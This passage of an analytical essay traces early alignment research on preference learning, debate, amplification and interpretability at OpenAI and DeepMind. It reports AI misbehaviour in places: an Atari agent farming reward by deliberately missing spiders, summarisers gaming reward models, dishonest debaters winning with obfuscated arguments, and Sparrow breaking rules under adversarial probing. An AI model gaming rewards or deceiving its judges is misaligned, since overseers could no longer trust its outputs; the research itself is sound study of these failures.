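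The debaters tried to win by any means the rules allowed, and Barnes then changed the rules to favour honesty. She told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this. It was still a practical way to look for weaknesses. A debate needs only two debaters and a judge, whereas a trial of amplification with 30 linked questions would need 30 people so that nobody knew the whole context.

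One of the improved rules adds a form of cross-examination that is possible with software but not with people. During a debate, the system can save a copy of each debater. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to anything said since. A debater that changes its story to escape a difficult question is likely to contradict its earlier copy. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) refers readers to a write-up by Barnes and Christiano for a thorough explanation.

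The trials also exposed a problem that cross-examination didn't solve. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false answer with a calculation of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows the answer is false, perhaps from solving the problem in another way, but can't find the mistake. The judge has time to check only one step. If the honest debater picks a step at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the mistake. Otherwise the judge sees a correct step and sides with the dishonest debater.

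The judge can't just accept the complaint that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound calculation. Questioning an earlier copy of the liar may not help either, since the liar might not know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in late 2020 and called such arguments "obfuscated arguments." They contradict the central claim of debate because they make it easier to lie than to refute the lie. Irving later told Filan in an interview that Barnes and Christiano had overcome some obstacles but weren't sure how to overcome one.

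The original theory hid this problem by assuming that debaters had unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, Bob always knows which half contains the lie, but a real debater might know that the total is wrong without being able to count either half. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed a related weakness by designing debates in which the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computing. Obfuscation remained a research topic. The same three researchers wrote *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which is cited in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) still made the case for debate conditional on solving several open problems.

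OpenAI deserves credit for the evidence Barnes found, because it paid her to look for weaknesses in its own researchers' proposal. DeepMind or a university could also have afforded the trials, which needed no special computers. A theorist might have found the flaw without any trials, since Irving and colleagues had already said that a better theory should drop the assumption of unlimited computing power. But their informal cat-and-dog games had left them thinking that lying was extremely difficult, and it took people arguing about harder questions to show how a liar could win.

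## What did OpenAI's computing power and models add?

A university could have run the experiments in the founding papers. OpenAI's resources began to matter when its researchers moved preference learning from games to language. The method then needed a large language model to start from, and few organisations could train one.

### The bill for the four papers

| Paper | What the work needed | Cost | Could a university have paid? |
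|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* | No experiments | The authors' time | Yes |
| Preference learning | Standard games and simulated robots, one graphics processor for each Atari agent, human judges | About $61 for each Atari agent, including the judges | Yes |
| Debate | Free pictures of digits, a small network as judge, a search program | Probably small | Yes |
| Amplification | Small networks and computer-generated puzzles | Probably small | Very likely |

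The digit debates were simple, but with six pixels and nine wrong digits, the search tried about 540,000 continuations for each picture. Even so, the judge was so small that ordinary equipment could have handled the calculation. For amplification, Christiano and colleagues saved computing by having the assistant read each puzzle once and then answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. They expected that realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model, and in 2018 nobody had one good enough.

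The price of a successful run leaves out the failed ones. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Matthew Rahtz describes rebuilding the preference-learning system alone as a side project. It took him about eight months and $850 of rented computing, plus time on his university's cluster. He spent a couple of months tracking down a mistake in how his program scaled rewards and pixels. Later he found that settings he had trusted worked in only one of three repeat runs, so he had to run every test several times.

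Rahtz had a published method to copy and knew that it worked, so inventing it must have taken more attempts. But even ten times his spending would have been only $8,500. He guessed that about $25,000 of computing credit, the amount OpenAI's Scholars programme provided, would let someone stop worrying about the cost. Many university departments could have afforded that. The paper didn't depend on OpenAI's computers, though they probably saved Christiano and his co-authors some waiting by running many experiments at once.

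### The failed prototype of 2017

Christiano wanted to move on to language almost immediately. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with help from Alec Radford, later the first author of the GPT and GPT-2 papers. They applied preference learning to an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time while updating a running memory. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Irving, who joined OpenAI that summer, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the attempt hadn't worked.

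Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and to have an early prototype of amplification with language models around the end of that year. He now says both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

These accounts are too brief to show whether the network was too weak or the training needed more work. Either way, OpenAI's computers and staff weren't enough in 2017. That same year, Google introduced the Transformer, which can relate each word in a passage directly to the others and works well at much larger sizes. OpenAI built the GPT series on it. Irving recalls that Google Brain was also exploring language models, as was DeepMind to a lesser extent, so Christiano could have waited for a better model at either lab instead.

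### Teaching GPT-2 what people like

By 2019 OpenAI had a language model good enough to train with human feedback. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Amodei, Christiano and Irving were among its eight authors.

In the simplest tasks, GPT-2 generated four possible continuations of a short passage from a book. A person then picked the happiest one or, in a separate experiment, the most vividly descriptive. The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2 because scoring the text required understanding it.

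A model trained in this way can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

*R* = *r* − *β* ln(*p*<sub>new</sub> / *p*<sub>old</sub>).

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and *p*<sub>new</sub> and *p*<sub>old</sub> are the probabilities that the tuned model and the original would write the text. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiments on news articles it was 0.1, so if the tuned model was 100 times as likely as the original to write a summary, that summary lost about 0.46 points. The penalty keeps the tuned model close to the original, so the result depends heavily on how good the original is. Because the original already writes fluently, people need to teach the tuned model only what kind of text they want.

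About 5,000 choices were enough for the two style tasks. Raters preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time on the happiness task and 86% on the description task.

Summaries went less well. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices for each of two tasks, summarising news articles and summarising Reddit posts. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. But the model was mostly copying. It took whole sentences from the original text 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and raters could check them quickly. Raters even slightly preferred a program that always repeated the first three sentences.

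More computing power would not have solved this problem, because the raters were rewarding the wrong thing. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, they agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and chance agreement would be 25%.

OpenAI had a head start with models the size of GPT-2, but outsiders could already do similar work. At about the same time, Florian Böhm and five co-authors, none of whom co-wrote OpenAI's papers, trained a reward model on people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to train a summarising system. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that this group had studied news summaries in more detail, and described their own work as broader and larger. Ziegler's team also published code, though it worked only with a version of GPT-2 about one sixth the size of the one they had used. The independent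 writer Gwern Branwen applied OpenAI's method to GPT-2 in *GPT 2 preference learning*.

### Better summaries from larger models

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained the raters more carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work throughout. The raters now agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons between two summaries, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

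The team collected 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred the smaller tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. For the tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 65%, even after the researchers corrected for that model's longer summaries.

Larger models also made better reward models. Doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If those trends held, increasing the model from 1.3 billion to 6.7 billion parameters improved accuracy as much as collecting about 15 times as many comparisons. An organisation with large models could therefore reach the same accuracy with far fewer human comparisons.

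The method's basic weakness remained in larger models. When the researchers trained a model too hard against an early reward model, its summaries got worse even as their predicted scores rose. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

Reinforcement learning on the larger model used the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days. At an assumed $3 an hour, this would have cost about $23,000. The raters worked for thousands of hours and might well have cost more. A well-funded university group could have paid for both, but it would have struggled to train the starting model.

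Without OpenAI's models, the team might still have used one from Google. Stiennon and colleagues compared their work with T5, a language model Google had released. On news articles, their larger model nearly matched a version of T5 trained for news summaries when the summaries were of similar length. OpenAI was therefore not the only source of a capable model in 2020, although T5 might not have responded as well to preference learning.

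### Tuning GPT-3

The gap was much wider for GPT-3 itself, which has 175 billion parameters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned it into InstructGPT, a model that carries out requests. GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, so it often failed to do what people wanted. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

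About 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 requests, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the reward model. Reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 requests, which needed no human answers.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks where answers should have used only the text provided, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's.

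In the best-known result, raters preferred the smallest version of InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The raters were judging answers to requests like those OpenAI's customers sent. A small model's helpful attempt can be more useful than a large model's irrelevant reply, so the result doesn't mean that the small model knew more.

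Ouyang and colleagues reported the computing used for the largest model in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a quadrillion calculations a second.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's original training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's original training | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating the contractors' answers | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

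Suppose a rented graphics processor performs 30 trillion calculations a second and costs $3 an hour. The two tuning steps would then cost about $156,000, and the original training about $8.7 million. These figures cover only the final runs, but Ouyang and colleagues say the experimental runs and the contractors' work also cost only a fraction of what OpenAI spent to train GPT-3.

Tuning GPT-3 was cheap for OpenAI because it had already paid to train the model. A university might have raised the money for tuning, but could hardly have raised enough for the original training. It also could not download GPT-3, as it could T5, because OpenAI sold access to the model without publishing its parameters.

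A university might still have reproduced the result with the small model. If training compute rises in proportion to size, the original training of a model with 1.3 billion parameters takes about 27 petaflop/s-days, or roughly $65,000 at the same assumed prices. The university could have paid for access to GPT-3 to make the comparison. OpenAI needed GPT-3 to build the best version of InstructGPT, but not to show that preference learning worked on instructions.

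OpenAI's customers provided another advantage. Most of the requests came from people trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. In one sample, almost 46% of the requests asked the model to write something and 11% asked it to brainstorm, whereas public collections of language tasks contained more questions with definite answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of these collections and compared the resulting models with one that imitated the contractors. Raters preferred the models trained on public collections only 27% and 30% of the time, while they preferred InstructGPT to the same imitating model 73% of the time.

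Other organisations could have paid for a substitute for these customers. OpenAI initially did this itself. GPT-3's users seldom gave the model direct instructions, so OpenAI paid contractors to write some and trained the first InstructGPT models on those.

### Was early access worth much?

Early access to GPT-3 clearly helped research on preference learning, though Christiano doubts that preference learning mattered as much as people think. In his post on RLHF, he argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over a model trained only by imitation suggests a larger gap, at least on the requests OpenAI tested. Commenting on the post, Oliver Habryka gave preference learning most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that the product was easy to use and that people hadn't realised how good language models already were.

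But Christiano and Irving wanted language models mainly to go beyond preference learning, and early access helped much less with that. Christiano admitted in the same discussion that he had expected debate and methods for splitting up questions to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He was wrong by a factor of about 100. Curie had about 6.7 billion parameters, so if he meant parameters, the methods needed a model with about 670 billion, nearly four times as many as GPT-3.

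*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could correct a text when given written feedback, and found that only the largest models, with about 175 billion parameters, used the feedback accurately. A model that can't reliably act on a simple correction is unlikely to do well in debate, where it has to respond to an opponent's criticism, or in amplification, where it has to use other models' answers.

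Christiano said that the most convincing argument against the impact of his own work was that most of the methods meant to follow preference learning didn't work very well on GPT-3 and seem to have started working only later. Researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop preference learning and, in the meantime, studied approaches that work on smaller models. Barnes's debates between people are a good example, because they exposed a serious flaw in debate without using any language model.

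Waiting would have had disadvantages too. Christiano argues that researchers learn more from building a simple system and watching it fail than from predicting its failures. Debate also reuses parts of preference learning, so practice with one should help with the other. OpenAI got some early experience with harder tasks in 2021, when its researchers used human feedback to train models to summarise whole books. People find such summaries difficult to check because they would have to read the book first.

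OpenAI's models let researchers apply preference learning to language sooner, and gave OpenAI's own researchers useful practice. The models helped much less with debate and amplification, because GPT-3 wasn't good enough for either.

### What outsiders can do now

Researchers outside the large laboratories no longer have to train a model from scratch. They can download open-weight models, whose parameters are public, or pay to use stronger models that run on a company's computers. OpenAI's methods have still been hard to copy. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that the open-source community had struggled to reproduce InstructGPT's training. Small programming details could make the training unstable, answers to open-ended requests were hard to evaluate, and each attempt took a long time.

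The paper therefore reproduced the simpler summarising experiment of 2020 instead. This reproduction came three and a half years after OpenAI's original, even though Stiennon and colleagues had published all their comparisons. By then, a lack of money or models was probably a smaller obstacle than a lack of the practical knowledge that OpenAI's staff had gained by building the system.

Outsiders have made more progress with debate. In a 2022 experiment by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, people answered questions about a short story that they had little time to read. Hearing arguments for different answers didn't make them significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used questions from the same collection and reported better results. Its judges couldn't read the story at all, but they could ask the debaters questions and decide when to end the debate, and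 the debaters could quote from the story. The debaters were people, so this experiment needed no advanced model either.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) came closer to what Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Training language models to win debates against copies of themselves raised the accuracy of the judge, another model, by about 4%. A small research group can now test the central idea of debate on real text, which OpenAI couldn't do when it published the proposal.

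The gain was modest, and the judge still knew less than the debaters because it couldn't read the story. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reviews such experiments and reports that when the debaters have no extra information, debate does not significantly improve on asking the weaker judge model directly. This is a serious limitation because debate is meant to supervise systems that reason better than their judges, even when both have seen the same facts. Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient substitute for a difference in ability, but it doesn't change how well the judge reasons.

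The most capable models haven't solved this problem. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that models still can't get beyond "a couple of turns" of adversarial argument before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas people can argue for hours and exchange dozens or even hundreds of points. He takes this as proof that today's experiments don't show how debate would work between systems much more capable than people.

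Irving nevertheless thinks that researchers can make progress without the best models. He said that large laboratories mostly study future systems by training models as close to them as possible, but researchers elsewhere can design small experiments around one expected problem or analyse it mathematically. Some of the recent alignment results he finds most promising came from small experiments on open models, including work at the UK AI Security Institute, his former employer. These results concern how a model's character changes during training, an area where he expects mathematical theory to be especially useful.

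## What did OpenAI's colleagues and managers add?

OpenAI also gave its safety researchers colleagues to argue with, some of whom changed the work. Amodei talked Christiano into using feedback from real people. Irving pressed for language models and built a larger team to train them. The team used tools it wrote while colleagues were still developing GPT-2. Ryan Lowe later led the effort to put preference learning into OpenAI's products.

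The main source for all of this is Christiano's memory. He wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, more than five years after the first of these events, to defend his work against critics. He had little to gain by crediting Amodei, Irving and Lowe, so his outline is probably right, but the post gives each of them only a sentence or two.

A colleague's help counts in OpenAI's favour only if the two people wouldn't have worked together otherwise. Amodei and Christiano had already worked together on *Concrete Problems*.

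### Amodei's advice to use real people

In 2017, Christiano considered showing only that an agent could learn from a practical number of simulated judgements. Amodei argued that going straight to real people's judgements would be more compelling.

The published paper shows roughly what the simpler version would have looked like, because Christiano and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated judgements. They repeated these three or five times for each task but ran the human experiments only once, and they used simulated judgements to test which parts of the method mattered. They could therefore have produced most of the graphs without human judges.

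The backflip needed human judges, because a program can't choose the better of two backflips unless somebody has already written a rule for scoring them. A simulation also couldn't have shown whether people's mistakes would ruin the training. In the Atari games, training on human judgements often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated ones. The hopping robot improved unevenly because one contractor didn't keep to the usual schedule. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had tested their method on simulated judgements in 2012, so another paper using only simulated judgements would have been a smaller advance.

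A July 2017 interview with Wiblin suggests why Amodei cared about being persuasive. He said many people at OpenAI doubted that anyone could do concrete safety work yet, and he hoped *Concrete Problems* and the preference paper would change their minds. Some colleagues were convinced, but others thought the preference paper was ordinary machine learning and couldn't see what it had to do with much more capable AI. Amodei didn't mention his advice to Christiano, but it fits his aim of persuading colleagues.

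Later results also support the advice. Ziegler and colleagues trained one version of GPT-2 on people's choices of the happiest text and another on a program's scores for how positive a text sounded. Raters preferred the version trained on people's choices 77% of the time.

Without Amodei, Christiano would probably have published a less striking paper first and used human judges in the next one, since he wanted to make human feedback practical and the judges cost very little. Amodei deserves credit for the better paper, but OpenAI deserves less because he could have given the same advice as a co-author at Google.

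### Irving's push towards language

Christiano and Irving each give the other credit for the move to language. Christiano recalls that both of them thought language models were the most important thing to study, but that Irving "had more conviction about that". Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that when he arrived in 2017, Christiano was already writing down ways to split up problems using language. In 2022, Irving had described the move to Filan as a conclusion that he, Christiano and Amodei reached together. Their safety methods involved people and machines talking through problems, so they needed to test the methods in words.

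Irving went further, and by 2018 he believed that language models and reinforcement learning could lead all the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He promised Amodei a document called "Language is enough to get to AGI" and wrote it in early 2019. He says other people at OpenAI thought the same.

Christiano had already planned a language version for the first half of 2018, so OpenAI would probably have tried one even without Irving. Irving's main contribution may have been to keep going after the prototype with Radford failed and hire enough people to make the next attempt work.

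Records from the time confirm that the team grew. In July 2017, Amodei told Wiblin that a third safety researcher, probably Irving, would start within weeks. By April 2019, OpenAI had four safety subteams, according to the slides for Irving's talk *Safety at OpenAI* (2019). Irving led the Reflection subteam, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking (2024). Its job was to train AI systems by asking people questions.

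Christiano might not have built such a team himself, since he had long expected to go back to theory. He wrote in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, that he would probably have done so sooner if Irving's departure hadn't left him in charge. Amodei could have hired another manager, but without Irving the language work would probably have started later or stayed smaller.

Irving also hired Beth Barnes, whose trials with human debaters exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments. He now recalls that the problem turned up first in those trials, but he had already described something close to it in his 2019 slides. In the slides' example, Alice argues that there are no black swans because Bob is clever and would have found one. If Bob isn't clever enough, his failure to find one proves little, and the judge can't tell how clever he is. Barnes and Christiano published their account about a year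 and a half later. Barnes's early results may have influenced the slides, or Irving may have seen part of the problem on his own, in which case the trials mattered a little less than he remembers.

Colleagues didn't always change each other's minds. Irving remembers arguing with Amodei at a blackboard in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving doubted that this would hold for systems more intelligent than people, since none of the training data would come from such systems. There is no sign that the argument changed either man's research, and they still disagree.

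### Tools built alongside GPT-2

Irving's team was working on language models while other people at OpenAI were still developing GPT-2, so, according to Christiano, it had to build much of the software it needed to train large models. But it could consult the people building those models. Amodei, Radford and Jeffrey Wu co-wrote both the GPT-2 paper and the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. The latter paper also thanks Scott Gray for help with low-precision training, which saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer digits. These author lists and acknowledgements date from 2019, so this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

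The software was hard to get right because it collected people's choices, retrained the reward model and tuned the language model all at once, so a bug in any part could break the whole process. One night, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever people liked least. The mistake also reversed the penalty for drifting away from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

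Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be better to collect choices in batches and train each part separately. An outside group could have learned the same lesson, but only after OpenAI released a model, and without help from the people who built it. Being at OpenAI probably saved Irving's team many months, though it didn't help with the four founding papers.

### Lowe and the move into products

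After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the summarising system until it seemed ready for use in products. Some members began to apply the method to products. Lowe ended up leading this effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT.

Christiano's post doesn't describe what Lowe decided or which problems he solved. Other people had started the work before he led it, so OpenAI would probably have finished it without him, though perhaps more slowly. The work would have been harder without OpenAI's product and customers.

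### Do safety researchers need to work beside the builders?

The experience of Irving's team supports a common argument for doing safety research inside a leading AI company. Amodei described this argument to Wiblin in 2017 as OpenAI's general view, saying that researchers had to be at the forefront of AI to work on safety and that being there would make it easier to build safety into the final system. He had joined OpenAI partly to think about safety alongside people already doing AI research.

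In 2018, while he worked at OpenAI, Christiano distinguished between doing safety research and getting it used. To work out how to make AI safe, he thought, researchers needed good machine learning colleagues but didn't need to be at the very best laboratory. To get their methods used, they did need to be inside the organisation building the most powerful systems. He doubted that a company would apply what the field had learned unless people who had made safety their career took part in the project. But he thought they could move there when dangerous systems seemed close, rather than picking a company years in advance.

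The founding papers were attempts to work out new methods. By Christiano's reasoning, he could have written his share of them at Google Brain or DeepMind, and possibly at Berkeley. This is fairly strong evidence, because he was playing down an advantage of his own employer. By the same reasoning, OpenAI has a better claim to credit for InstructGPT, where the challenge was to get a known method into a product.

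Leike thought even the research should happen inside the company. In December 2019, while at DeepMind, he told the Future of Life Institute that anyone working on alignment should want to be part of the project that builds AGI. He argued that nobody could add safety at the end, because safety would depend on how the developers combined many parts into one training procedure. He thought researchers therefore had to understand the technology in detail, and that theory alone couldn't guide the builders well enough.

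He gave an example of what researchers learn by building things. In the Atari game Hero, players earn points for shooting spiders. An agent trained with a reward model learned to stand close to a spider, fire, and turn away so the shot missed. The reward model rewarded it each time, apparently because a hit looked certain, and the spider survived, so the agent could do it again. Few people would have predicted this from theory. But the experiment needed only an old video game, so it shows the value of experiments more than the value of doing them at a leading laboratory.

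Amodei made a better argument for large models to the Future of Life Institute in 2022. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. A language model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, he said, while one with a hundred billion got the answer right 70% or 80% of the time. Researchers who have only small models can't study the dangers that come with such abilities. Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, since by then he ran a company that trained large models. His point is sound, but it doesn't apply to the papers of 2016 to 2018, whose experiments needed no large models.

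Working beside the people who build AI systems can also narrow what safety researchers do. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the companies do hardly any theory because experiments have gone so well for them. Christiano wrote in his Q&A that OpenAI wasn't the best place for the theoretical work he wanted to do. Irving now thinks many safety researchers at the companies should move to governments or nonprofits, because each additional person at a company makes less difference. By the same reasoning, joining OpenAI made sense in 2017, when a third safety researcher increased the team by half.

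Even if safety researchers needed to work beside the people building leading AI systems, nobody had to found OpenAI for that. They could have joined Google Brain or DeepMind, which were already building such systems. Christiano said in 2018 that people concerned about safety should start a new AI developer only if they had a very strong reason, because agreements are harder to reach when there are more developers.

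### A group older than OpenAI

Several of these working relationships predated the company. Amodei and Olah had been colleagues at Google Brain and had written *Concrete Problems* with Christiano and John Schulman. Irving also came from Google Brain, though that doesn't prove he worked with them there.

The Amodeis gave a similar account of the seven people who left to found Anthropic, telling the Future of Life Institute in 2022 that members of the group had worked together at Google Brain, at OpenAI, in universities and at start-ups, and that many knew each other from physics. People who have left to start a competitor may prefer to trace their partnership to somewhere outside OpenAI, and only two of the seven are among the five researchers in question here. But the names on *Concrete Problems* support their claim that members of the group had worked together outside OpenAI.

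The group also had a funder in common, Open Philanthropy, which four of the *Concrete Problems* authors advised. Filan lists Christiano as one of its technical advisers. Christiano was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a board member of Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to split up hard questions. He therefore had several places outside OpenAI to find collaborators, and perhaps money.

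The researchers didn't need to share an office either. A team in San Francisco and one in London wrote the preference paper together. Leike was still at DeepMind when Ziegler and colleagues thanked him for comments on their 2019 paper.

OpenAI mostly gave Amodei, Olah and Christiano, who were already a group, a shared workplace. It did more for Irving and Christiano, whose conversations led to the debate proposal, because they seem to have started working closely together only there. It also mattered more for the language work, which needed many people working on the same software every day, than for papers that a few authors could write from different cities.

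### What DeepMind's safety staff could have offered

By 2019 DeepMind had its own safety organisation, structured similarly to OpenAI's. The table compares the subteams in Irving's April slides with those Leike described in December.

| Research question | OpenAI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| How can people teach an AI system what they want? | Reflection, led by Irving | Agent alignment, led by Leike |
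| What is happening inside a neural network? | Clarity | Agent analysis, which also studied behaviour |
| Will a system stay reliable in difficult conditions? | Robustness | Researchers elsewhere in DeepMind |
| How do neural networks change as they grow? | Foresight | No separate safety subteam |
| What incentives will a system have? | No separate subteam | Incentive theory |

DeepMind's staff had also proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI assistants with reward models and then use the assistants to help judge harder tasks. Irving's slides list it as closely related to OpenAI's two methods, amplification and debate. Christiano would have found people at DeepMind who understood his ideas and were working on the same problem.

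They would probably have given him Amodei's advice too. When DeepMind announced the 2017 results, it stressed that people without technical expertise could teach the agent, which an experiment with a simulated judge couldn't have shown.

Colleagues at DeepMind might not have pushed Christiano towards language. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that researchers couldn't limit themselves to systems that answer questions, because people would want agents that act. He had in mind a system that could do most things a person can do with a mouse and keyboard. Christiano might therefore have spent longer on agents and games, and preference learning might have reached language models later.

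## What happened to the work when these people left?

All five researchers had left OpenAI's staff by May 2024, and where their work continued is a rough test of whether the researchers or OpenAI mattered more. It counts in the researchers' favour if the work followed them to new employers, and in OpenAI's if it carried on there. If both happened, neither is indispensable to the work any longer.

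The test is unreliable because people choose their moves. Someone whose project has stalled may switch to another subject. Researchers also tend to take colleagues along, so it is hard to tell whether the work followed one person or a whole team.

### Olah's research at three companies

Olah has studied the insides of neural networks at Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic. At Google in 2017, he, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization*, which describes how to find what a single artificial neuron responds to. A program starts with a picture of random noise and keeps adjusting the pixels until the neuron reacts as strongly as possible. If the picture fills with dogs' snouts, the neuron probably helps detect dogs.

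In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI traced the connections between neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers had built and published years earlier. They found a neuron that detects cars by combining the signals of neurons for windows and wheels. It reacts most strongly when the windows are at the top of the picture and the wheels are at the bottom. OpenAI paid for the team, but Olah could have studied the same network if he had stayed at Google. Schubert, who had also moved to OpenAI, co-wrote the paper, so at least two people continued this work after moving there.

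Anthropic's contribution was larger. In May 2024 Olah's team there published a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial language models. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the team trained a second network to describe the model's activity in terms of millions of separate features, only a few of which are active at any time. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned it up far beyond its normal level, the model described itself as the bridge. This experiment required access to the internals of a leading model, which few employers could have given Olah.

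OpenAI published a similar study of GPT-4 about two weeks later. Gabriel Goh, who co-wrote it, had also written *Zoom In* with Olah, so some of the expertise had stayed at OpenAI. Researchers outside the large laboratories had used the technique too. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied it to small public language models in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic published its first results.

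Olah didn't need OpenAI to do this research, and by 2024 OpenAI could do some of it without him. But none of the four founding papers was about interpretability, so his moves are weak evidence of whether those papers could have been written without OpenAI.

### Irving takes debate to DeepMind and beyond

Irving left for DeepMind after the GPT-2 experiments of 2019. He told Filan in 2022 that he had continued the same research there, first scaling up language models and then tuning them for safety methods. Resolution credits Irving with leading teams that built DeepMind's first large language models. DeepMind announced one of them, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, in December 2021.

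He had also brought a lesson from OpenAI. His team there had chosen summarising partly because they thought a judge would need only the article and the summary. He learned from later work that this was wrong. A good summary may explain a technical term or convert a price into another currency, using a definition or exchange rate that may not be in the article.

DeepMind's GopherCite, published in March 2022, avoided this restriction. It answered questions with supporting quotations from web pages it found, and it learned from human preferences. Irving saw it as preparation for debate. A debate has to end in claims that the judge can check, and few facts are already known to every judge. Quotations give the debaters many more checkable claims to argue from. Raters approved of 80% of GopherCite's answers to a set of factual questions and 67% of its answers to questions that called for longer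 explanations.

Another project from the same period used one language model to look for faults in another. The first model wrote as many as a million questions, the second answered them, and an automatic classifier flagged answers that looked offensive or false. Many false alarms were acceptable because people would check the much smaller set of flagged answers.

Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in September 2022, combined several of these ideas. It had 70 billion parameters, could search the web for evidence, and learned from people's preferences and their judgements of whether it had broken any of 23 rules. When people tried to trick it, it broke a rule 8% of the time. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the team had also trained a version to answer factual questions without being racist, and then taught it to write poetry. Its answers were still acceptable, but it readily wrote horribly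 racist poems.

Preference learning therefore moved to DeepMind quite easily, but full debates between AI systems did not. In 2022 Irving told Filan that he still hadn't implemented long debates with many rounds, and that most of the main uncertainties remained. DeepMind gave him money, colleagues and a model larger than GPT-3, so a lack of support probably wasn't the main obstacle.

The theory of debate made more progress, and work on it continued after Irving moved again. After writing the 2023 paper on efficient debate with his DeepMind colleagues Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, Irving became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and researches their risks. The three then worked together on the 2025 prover-estimator paper.

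That paper addresses the obfuscated arguments that Barnes had found at OpenAI. In its version of debate, one debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then pick an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

If a calculation has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, an honest estimator who can't find the mistake can still rate every step as 99.9% likely to be correct. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are correct is about 37%, so the judge has reason to doubt the result. The dishonest prover can truthfully object that one of the steps is certain, but raising one estimate from 99.9% to 100% hardly changes the chance that all the steps are correct.

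An honest prover with a correct calculation of the same length would face the same doubts. The method therefore works only if the true answer has an argument that small errors in the estimates can't overturn. This is a substantial restriction, and Irving said in 2026 that researchers still had no good solution to the obfuscated arguments problem.

DeepMind meanwhile kept testing debate without Irving. In 2024 its researchers published experiments in which weaker language models judged debates between stronger ones, and Irving was not a co-author. By then DeepMind and Irving could each continue without the other, although Brown-Cohen, who worked on both the experiments and the theory, linked them.

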